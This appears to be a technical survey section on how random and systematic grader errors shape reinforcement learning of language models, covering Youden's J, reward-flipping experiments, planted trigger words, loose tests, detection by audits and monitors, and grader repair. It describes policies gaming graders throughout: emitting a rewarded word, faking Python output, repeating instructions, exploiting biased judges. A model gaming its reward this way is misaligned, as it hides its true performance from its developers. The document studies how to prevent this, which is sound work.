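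## How random and systematic grader errors change learning

Nearly every grader makes mistakes, but policies often improve despite them. One reason is that training averages over many attempts, so random errors partly cancel out. Errors that consistently reward the same kind of wrong attempt don't cancel out, because the policy can learn to produce more attempts of that kind.

### How random errors weaken the signal

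Suppose a model grader sometimes misreads the refund agent's invoices. It accepts a wrong refund with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever else the attempt contains. A correct refund then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. Training can use only the difference:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the same relation for a single attempt, with an expected reward of a + J × true reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant a and leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

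If a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a correct refund earns 0.7 on average, a wrong one earns 0.1, and J is 0.6. When half the attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.4, so correct attempts earn 0.3 more than average and wrong ones 0.3 less. With a perfect grader, each difference would be 0.5, so the errors leave 60% of the signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a factor that depends on the policy's success rate. At a success rate of 50%, this factor hardly matters, and 61% of the signal remains. At 10%, only 49% of the signal remains, and 56% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Training still moves the policy in the right direction, because a correct attempt is seven times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

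At J = 0, correct and wrong attempts receive the same average reward. A grader that approves 70% of all refunds without checking them has a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, and training on its scores only makes the policy drift at random. When J is below zero, wrong attempts receive more reward on average than correct ones, so training favours the wrong attempts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the whole course of training. If p is the share of wrong attempts at a task, it changes at the rate

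dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version, there is one kind of correct attempt and one kind of wrong attempt. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong attempts die out or take over. If J is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

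To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives the average of five runs after 1,410 updates.

| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
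| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The claim about the final result is still a prediction, because the policies trained with errors were behind when training stopped.

At J = 0.3, the grader whose only errors were rejecting correct programs did less harm than the one whose only errors were accepting wrong ones. Conditions at the start of training explain this better than the formula for late training that Rad and colleagues relate it to. With about 13% of attempts correct, σ is 0.19 for the grader that wrongly rejects and 0.44 for the one that wrongly accepts, so J/σ and the predicted speed of learning are more than twice as large for the first. The late-training formula predicts the opposite result, because under it wrong attempts eventually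 die out faster if the grader never rejects correct work.

### Experiments that flip rewards

J doesn't measure how errors are distributed within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways and evaluated the policy on 90 other problems with correct tests. A score of 1 means every program passes every test.

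| What they flipped together | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group of attempts | 0.883 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 |
| All results for a single attempt | 0.863 |
| A single test result | 0.852 |

J is 0.8 in all four noisy conditions, but flipping all the verdicts in a group together did almost no damage. In the worked example, where three of eight attempts pass, flipping every verdict reverses every advantage, so the update goes in exactly the wrong direction. This happens on one encounter in ten, and the nine correct updates outweigh it. If each attempt has its own 10% chance of a flip, 57% of groups contain at least one wrong score, which also shifts the mean and standard deviation for the other attempts. Most of these comparisons rest on a few runs, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain.

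Errors that affect a whole group of attempts can have different effects on learning, even at the same error rate. If one random draw decides whether to flip every score in a group, a 10% rate reverses the advantages in one group in ten. Plesner and colleagues also analysed a grader that makes two separate draws per group, one for rejecting correct attempts and one for accepting wrong ones. With both rates at 10%, 81% of groups keep the right advantages and 1% get reversed ones. In the other 18%, all attempts get the same score and the policy learns nothing. The average signal is 0.8 of the true one with either grader, but the second rarely pushes the policy the wrong way.

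When Plesner and colleagues raised the rate of whole-group flips, the average of two late scores stayed within 1 point of the error-free result at rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%. It dropped sharply at rates of 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the data are consistent with anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. In a smaller trial on graduate-level science questions, flipping 30% of groups made no visible difference, but that was a single run.

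Gupta and Joshi compare several other experiments with wrong rewards, whose results seem to conflict. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

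Part of the disagreement comes from the length of training. If grader errors halve the speed of learning, a policy trained with them will be behind one trained without them when the developer stops both runs at the same step, even if it would have caught up with more training. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed amount of training.

They also penalised drift from the reference policy, which changes the theory's prediction. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy. The push is proportional to J, so a grader that makes more errors lowers the policy's final accuracy, however long training continues.

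Clipping, which limits how far one update can change an attempt's probability, also changes the effect of grader errors. Rad and colleagues' equation assumes updates so small that they rarely reach the limit. With larger updates, clipping can cut off a correct push and an opposing mistaken push at different points, so they no longer cancel as they would in a simple average. Clipping also limits the damage from any single wrong score. El Mansouri and colleagues had left it out, and restoring it in a short trial raised the result with flipped rewards by about 6 points.

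Models also differ, and J doesn't measure anything about the policy. The equation describes the policy's average course, but real groups contain only a handful of attempts, so chance pushes the policy off that course. As J shrinks, these deviations grow relative to the signal. This may be why a positive J wasn't enough for Llama-3.1-8B, though it doesn't explain why the Qwen model tolerated more error.

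Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but they studied a different kind of error. They replaced answer keys with wrong answers the model itself had given. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. About a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct. A wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, and in this study the model already tended to make that mistake.

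### When errors depend on the attempt

Cai and colleagues' formula assumes that a and b don't vary among correct attempts or among incorrect ones. They point out that real graders break this assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

For example, in one run Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge, a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's true score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With constant random errors, the expected reward is a + J × the true success rate, so for positive J the two rise and fall together. Here they diverged, so the error rates probably changed, although the judge scored training problems and the true score was measured on other problems. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge finished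 with a true score of 0.869. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one's approvals were more often wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such errors. They call an error *systematic* if it depends on the question or the output, for example on its wording or format. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model had to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. A faulty grader supplied the reward, while an exact one measured true performance throughout.

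They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two models not yet trained to follow instructions, for 500 updates. Each update used 64 new questions with four attempts at each. Questions never repeated, so the policy couldn't benefit from memorising a wrong answer. It could exploit a grader error only through a habit that worked on new questions.

The faulty graders made one kind of error each:

- accepting 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random, or rejecting as many correct ones
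- rejecting correct answers that used, or failed to use, a common mark for setting out formulas
- rejecting correct answers written in English
- accepting wrong answers that came within 10%, or within 100%, of the right number
- accepting any output that contained a particular word, such as "Certainly" or "python"

The table gives the share of correct answers to 500 fresh questions for most of these graders.

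| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

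Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and systematic false negatives as a *delay*, meaning that accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level reached with exact grading. That describes Qwen well, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers, so it had not caught up by the end of training.

Policies can also learn to avoid a systematic false negative. At first, the grader that rejected English rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both then learned arithmetic. But if a grader rejected every answer in a subject, no change of style would earn the reward.

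In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stalls below the level it would otherwise reach. The grader that accepted approximate answers was rewarding nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth update. All four attempts at a question then usually got the same score, so the policy got no signal to become more exact. With the grader that rewarded "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then do the sum, mostly correctly. Once the word guaranteed the reward, training no longer favored correct sums over wrong ones.

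A *collapse* is a fall in accuracy during training. The model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program, then made up the output because it had no tool for running code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

J does not predict this collapse. The grader accepted every correct answer, so b was always 0 and J could never fall below zero. But J averages over all wrong attempts, and those that contained "python" earned as much as correct ones, while the others earned nothing. The simple version of the theory can't represent this difference because it has only one kind of wrong attempt. The reward did not favor a correct sum over a fake program, and the fake program was much easier to produce on every question.

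### What makes a planted error dangerous

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t, which is the word or pattern that sets off the error. Let S_t be the set of outputs that contain t, and let A* be each output's advantage under the exact grader. Then

C(t) = average of A* over S_t

Suppose two of four attempts are correct, with true advantages of +1, and the other two are wrong, with true advantages of −1. C is +1 if only the correct attempts contain the trigger, −1 if only the wrong ones do, and 0 if one of each does. A positive C means that the trigger tends to appear in good attempts.

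The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a grader that accepted one particular three-word phrase. Between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's outputs contained each phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
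| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct work, like the first two, led to a plateau, with the model using them more and more but still doing the sums. "Let me verify" usually accompanied wrong answers, but it was rare enough that correct work grew faster, and the model stopped using the phrase. "Reason step by", which comes from the instructions in the prompt, was about twice as common at the start, and the model learned to repeat those instructions without giving an answer. Each phrase was tested in only one run, and the harmless and ruinous errors differed in frequency only by a factor of two, so the boundary between them is not precise.

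The effect also depends on how reliably a trigger earns the reward. When the grader accepted "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse, started to recover after about 100 updates, and finished below its level under exact grading. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and accuracy was close to that under exact grading, with a short delay. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but C(t) depends only on which outputs contain the word and whether they are correct, not on how often the grader accepts it. A simpler explanation is that correct answers always earned the reward, so once the model got more than half its sums right, doing the arithmetic earned more reward on average than writing "python".

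A grader that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the grader that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the right number or only below it. This grader made fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

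The effect of a grader error can also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect. But the model often collapsed when the grader accepted approximate answers, perhaps because it could produce them from the start. OLMo3-32B, the largest model tested, behaved like the two smaller base models.

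### Loose tests that barely affected ability

These errors were artificial, and each one earned reward on every question. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) studied errors that already existed in MBPP's tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them in advance.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 updates, five times with each of two graders. One grader ran the original tests, about three per task. The other ran a larger set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Zhang then used the larger set to score both groups of policies on 292 tasks they hadn't trained on.

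The policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained with the larger set. On the new tasks, the policies trained with the larger set were ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang decided beforehand to treat a gap below 1.5 points as harmless, which is a generous limit because training improved the models by only about two points. The interval is still consistent with the loose original tests having reduced that gain by roughly a third.

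About 15% of the rewarded attempts passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and Zhang examined all 2,821 of them. The program was wrong in 47.6% of these (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the rest failed because of errors in the larger set, such as rejecting a correct program or using input that the task didn't allow. The estimate was 68.8% under the first version of the classification rules and fell as Zhang refined them. For two other models, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

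The loose tests rewarded real bugs, but training didn't make these bugs more common. Their share of the rewarded attempts was flat for two of the three models and fell slightly for the third. Zhang also trained two of the models for 800 updates and again found no growth, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs on the tasks where these errors were most persistent. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and that the policy didn't learn to exploit the tests.

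The extra 8.37 points therefore arose mainly because the original tests passed more incorrect programs. On the training tasks, 50.0% of the programs from the policies trained with the original tests passed both sets of tests, and 50.4% of the programs from the policies trained with the larger set passed that set. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that both groups wrote correct programs about equally often.

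Zhang's results and those of Egashira and colleagues can both be true because a loose test usually accepts mistakes specific to one task. A wrong program that passes three tests for sorting a list won't pass the tests for finding prime numbers. But the word "python" earned the reward on every sum, so all the training questions reinforced the same habit, and the model carried it over to new questions.

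The loose tests also rarely gave wrong programs an advantage over correct ones. When a group contained both correct programs and false positives, they got the same reward. In the main model, every pass was a false positive in only about 12% of the groups with any pass, and in those groups training reinforced only programs that failed the larger test set. On the largest source of repeated errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't converged on one it could reproduce.

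Adding tests against wrong patches had no detectable effect on benchmark scores in the training comparison on SWE-Gym tasks, which is consistent with Zhang's result. That result may not extend to stronger policies or longer tasks, where a general shortcut such as altering the test program becomes possible. Zhang's average may also hide some damage. On new tasks whose original tests were also loose, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training with the original tests, but another model did 1.4 points better, so this remains uncertain.

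### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that a policy improved even when rewards had nothing to do with correctness, though J is then 0 and the policy shouldn't improve. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. For Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 version of the AIME competition.

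Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can favour what a model already tends to do. Suppose the clipping margin is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 hits the limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would hit it at 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. Qwen's mathematics model often reasons in the style of computer code, and reinforcing that habit would raise its score if answers reached that way are more often correct. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, reinforcing a similar habit lowered the score.

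Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards might therefore just help the model reproduce answers it had memorized.

Chen and colleagues reject the clipping explanation because they calculate that clipping's effect is too small to provide a useful signal. They also find gains in models other than Qwen, and they think the result depends on how strong the model is to begin with.

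These studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so they don't settle the dispute. Egashira and colleagues measured how much a score can change without new knowledge. Their untrained Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of sums right with the randomness used in training, and 53.3% when they made only its word choice less random. A training method that also makes word choice less random could look successful even if its rewards carried no information. The memory test by Wu and colleagues is strong evidence against relying on MATH-500 for this model, whichever explanation of the gains is right.

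### What the wider literature supports

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their October 2026 survey that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and errors tied to particular questions either do limited harm or gradually lower accuracy. Policies that exploit biased rubric judges fit the same pattern.

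The error rate still matters for both random and systematic errors. In one study the survey cites, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a policy worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. The survey's categories are also harder to apply before training than after, because researchers often learn that a policy can exploit an error only when it does so. Conditional advantage and initial frequency can be used to predict exploitation, but the evidence for them comes from phrases planted in a single arithmetic task.

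The evidence is narrow in other ways. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most worked on mathematics, few used policies with more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results each come from a single run. The survey found no study that tested how errors in checking agents' work affect learning by training agents. The comparisons on SWE-Gym and in *Arctic-SWE* have begun to fill that gap for coding agents, but there are no similar comparisons yet for office work like the refund task.

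## Detecting and correcting wrong rewards

Moya and colleagues showed that reward can rise while the work gets worse. They also studied what causes this, whether a developer could notice it, and how to counter it. They write p for the share of attempts that the grader accepts and q for the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted attempts that are wrong. Their grader never rejects correct work, so the share of all attempts that are correct is p(1 − q).

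In the earlier example, p, which equals the average reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.60, but q rose from 0.10 to 0.50, so correctness fell from 0.36 to 0.30. If q had stayed at 0.10, correctness would have reached 0.54, so the growing share of errors cost 0.24. At any moment in training, correctness falls if

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

A growing hacked share therefore doesn't always make the policy worse, because acceptance may rise fast enough to make up for it.

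### Why the hacked share grows

The analysis divides attempts into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the grader accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which points in the direction that increases that probability fastest. If training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps, log(q/(1 − q)), which rises whenever q does, grows at the rate

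p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The last term is the *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted attempts. The term is never negative, and for fixed gradients it increases with q, so errors can reinforce themselves.

The first term in the brackets is the *leakage*. It is positive if the change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct attempts. For example, a grader might accept any refund of the amount the customer paid, without checking the return deadline. If most rejected attempts fail because the agent never issues a refund, training mainly teaches it to issue refunds, which may increase late refunds even more than valid ones. If most fail because the agent ignores the shop's documents, training teaches it to read them, which could make late refunds rarer. Leakage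 is then negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three responses, one of each kind, and has a separate adjustable score for each. Leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so q grows only if it is already above one half. In a language model, the groups share weights, and q can start growing from a much lower value.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with artificial responses and a policy that began with p at 2/3. When q began at 0.1, reward and correctness both rose. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. They then kept the initial q at 0.3 and changed only the rejected responses, so that leakage began at +1, −1 or −3, compared with a hack bias of 1.2. Correctness soon fell when leakage began at +1, fell later at −1 and rose throughout at −3. All three runs began with the same share of errors among accepted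 attempts, so a developer couldn't have used that share to predict the outcome.

### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, find accepted errors by searching the training record for suspicious patterns, even if the record contains every prompt, attempt, score, gradient and version of the policy.

Two shops could use the same grader that ignores the deadline, where one is happy to refund late returns and the other isn't, but neither has written this down. If both start from the same model and make the same random choices, their first attempts are identical, and so are the scores, the training updates and all later attempts. Both shops end up with the same record, although the first has rewarded no errors and the second may have rewarded thousands. An alarm that depends only on the record therefore goes off for both shops or for neither.

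Knowing that some accepted attempts are wrong isn't enough to identify them. However the accepted attempts are labeled correct or wrong, swapping the two labels fits the scores equally well. A program that labels an attempt from the record alone is right under one labeling and wrong under the other. Preventing errors is hard for the same reason. If an update makes errors rarer without making correct attempts rarer under one labeling, it makes correct attempts rarer without making errors rarer under the other. A penalty for drifting from the reference policy still limits the damage. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 keeps the share of accepted errors within 10 percentage points of its value under the reference policy. But the penalty doesn't determine whether that share rises or falls, and it also limits gains in correct work.

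The proof assumes that the grader and the tasks stay fixed, that the grader never rejects correct work, and that nothing outside the record links an attempt's content to its correctness. The last assumption is the most restrictive. Reading a returns policy and working out what it requires provides such a link, so the proof doesn't rule out a monitor that understands the task.

If the grader also rejects correct work, detection is no easier, because the same pairs of opposite divisions remain possible. Reducing accepted errors then no longer guarantees more correct work, since correct attempts that the grader rejects may also be disappearing. If the grader or the tasks change, p and q can shift even if the policy doesn't, and the growth formula leaves out this effect.

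Practical detectors rely on outside knowledge, such as the list of suspicious actions that the Qwen team's behaviour monitor uses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that looked for artificial exploits in coding agents' traces. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 on exploits the study classed as semantic. In another study, an auditing agent flagged all six training runs in which the policy had exploited a biased judge, even though the agent had no knowledge of that judge.

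A third method detects shortcuts from the model's internal activity. Researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern of activity that accompanied shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it. The share of attempts that exploited the grader fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its answers was much less effective, and 72.3% of attempts still exploited the grader.

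### Correcting the policy with audits

An *audit* determines whether an accepted attempt is correct, for example by having an expert check it. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change to the weights would most increase accepted errors, then move the weights in the opposite direction. Without modification, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of each audited error. Because the same weights produce all attempts, the correction can also make correct attempts rarer.

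The *projected* form removes the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. The rest has no immediate effect on the acceptance rate, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct attempts. Accepted errors become rarer only if this correction is stronger than the ordinary reward's push towards them.

A developer can estimate the number of errors among accepted attempts by auditing a random quarter of them and counting each error found four times. The estimate is right on average but noisier than a full audit. It doesn't cover attempts that had no chance of being audited.

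Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one wrong digit before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and failing examples, then trained for 20 rounds with 16 attempts per round. The results table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

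| Training | Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction, all accepted attempts audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

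With GRPO alone, the reward indicated near-perfect success while correct answers almost disappeared. Auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts prevented this. With the projected correction, that took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection helped mainly at the start. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. By the end, the simpler raw correction had slightly higher average correctness in every comparison.

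The errors in this task were unusually easy to correct because there was one obvious shortcut, the model already used it often, and the audits were always right. In the runs with full auditing, the developer effectively had an exact grader and could have trained on its verdicts directly, so the results with partial auditing matter more in practice.

Auditing agents' attempts would take far more time. If half the attempts in the three training runs on unaudited SWE-Gym tasks had passed, auditing a quarter of the passes at five minutes each would take 320 hours. Auditors with only five minutes per attempt also approve convincing errors, and the guarantee doesn't cover auditors who repeatedly make the same mistake.

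### Adjusting for known error rates

If a grader's errors are random, a developer who knows their rates can adjust the training without finding the individual errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. As before, a is the probability of accepting a wrong attempt and b the probability of rejecting a correct one. The *backward correction* changes each score to

corrected reward = (score − a) / (1 − a − b)

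If a grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts (a = 0.1) and rejects 30% of correct ones (b = 0.3), the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted attempt and about −0.17 for a rejected one. Correct attempts then average 1 and wrong attempts average 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The correction divides by J = 1 − a − b, so a small J produces large, noisy rewards. Overestimating the error rates also made the results worse.

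The *forward correction* needs only b. It multiplies an attempt's contribution to the update by

b if the grader accepts the attempt, and b − 1 if it rejects it

With b = 0.3, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7. Correct attempts have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones have an average weight of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. Making wrong attempts less likely makes correct ones more likely, because the probabilities of all attempts add up to one.

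Both formulas only shift or rescale the original score. If a and b are constant and J is positive, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, so the corrections can change only its size and random variation. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the backward correction completely. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update, and some of the measured gain may come from this change rather than from knowledge of the error rates.

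For mathematics, they combined the forward correction with a rule-based answer checker. During training, they sent a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that recognises correct answers in unexpected forms. If the rule accepts 60 answers and rejects 100, and TinyV accepts 2 of 10 sampled rejections, the rule has probably rejected about 20 correct answers. The estimate of b is 20/(60 + 20) = 0.25. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

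| Model | Untrained | Rule alone | Rule, with rejected answers rechecked | Recheck and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. The gains were much larger in an artificial test where the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training scored 17.6, below the untrained model's 20.3, while the backward and forward corrections reached 31.2 and 31.9. J was positive for both formats, so the simple theory predicts that the model would improve slowly without correction. Something else in the set-up must have contributed to the decline.

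Gupta and Joshi estimated the error rates of reward models on labelled examples, applied a similar correction, and report gains of up to 6.7 points. But when Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The survey found no test of either method against an error that the policy can exploit. The formulas are unlikely to help against such an error because they treat all accepted attempts alike.

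### Rechecking with a second grader

Rechecking rejected answers targets false negatives and saves computing time, because the second grader doesn't process the answers that the rule accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Training with TinyV as the second grader added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues combined a rule with a language model for mathematics, which added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer.

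Cai and colleagues also used TinyV, but rechecking alone scored lower than the rule for three of their four models. A second grader like TinyV can only accept more answers, so it may add false positives while removing false negatives. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct, and the rule accepts 16 of them and no wrong ones. If the second grader accepts 90% of the correct answers it rechecks and 5% of the wrong ones, it adds about 3.6 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. J still rises from 0.80 to 0.93, so rechecking helps if the new errors are random. If the errors share a pattern that the policy can reproduce, rechecking may do more harm than good. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so it isn't clear whether such errors explain the difference.

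A more accurate checker doesn't guarantee a better reward either. The xVerify model classified answers far more accurately than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

To catch false positives, the second grader has to examine accepted attempts. Several language-model judges could do this together, but their shared errors are hard to remove. In one study, methods that combined the judges' verdicts and accounted for these errors closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. A method in another study did better and stopped two stock phrases from causing wrong verdicts. Neither study used the combined verdicts in reinforcement learning.

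### Alternating with a trusted grader

If an accurate grader takes too many resources to use all the time, a developer can use it at intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments, alternating an exact grader with one that accepted a planted error. When they used the exact grader at one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step.

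The schedule matters because it sets the average reward for a wrong answer. With exact grading at one step in ten, a wrong answer that triggers the planted error earns 0.9 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1. If the wrong answer is much easier to produce, a difference of 0.1 may be too small to train the policy away from it. With exact grading at every second step, the difference is 0.5, the same as in the earlier runs where the faulty grader accepted "python" only half the time and accuracy didn't collapse.

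Even with the frequent schedule, the policy kept producing the trigger word. An exact grader accepts a correct sum with or without that word, so it doesn't discourage it. If the developer later stopped using the exact grader, the habit would still be there to exploit.

Expensive labels may help more if the developer chooses carefully where to use them. In one experiment in the survey, the answer key was the policy's own most common answer to each question. Buying correct labels for 20% of the questions prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those questions deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Random audits gave a different result, but the tasks and types of reward differ too much for a direct comparison.

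### Attacking a grader to repair it

Developers can also look for grader errors before the policy exploits them. In a loop, one model searches for wrong attempts that pass, and another changes the grader to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that such a loop repaired 9 of the 11 vulnerable coding tasks in Rajan's audit for a total of $3.60. The loop ran each new test before accepting it.

The same approach works on judges. Researchers in another study searched a judge's own likely outputs for short strings that made it accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, while the median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the improvement in the average. The repaired judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused with the original judges. But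 a fresh search found new strings that made the repaired judges accept wrong answers in 8.75% to 31% of cases, so one round of repair didn't remove the weakness.

For agents that use tools, strengthening the graders and their environment reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the success rate. The evaluation used existing models, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn to do during training.

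Repairs can start where errors are most common. Checking 16 attempts per task was enough to predict which of the loose Python tests in Chuyifei Zhang's study would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false rewards.

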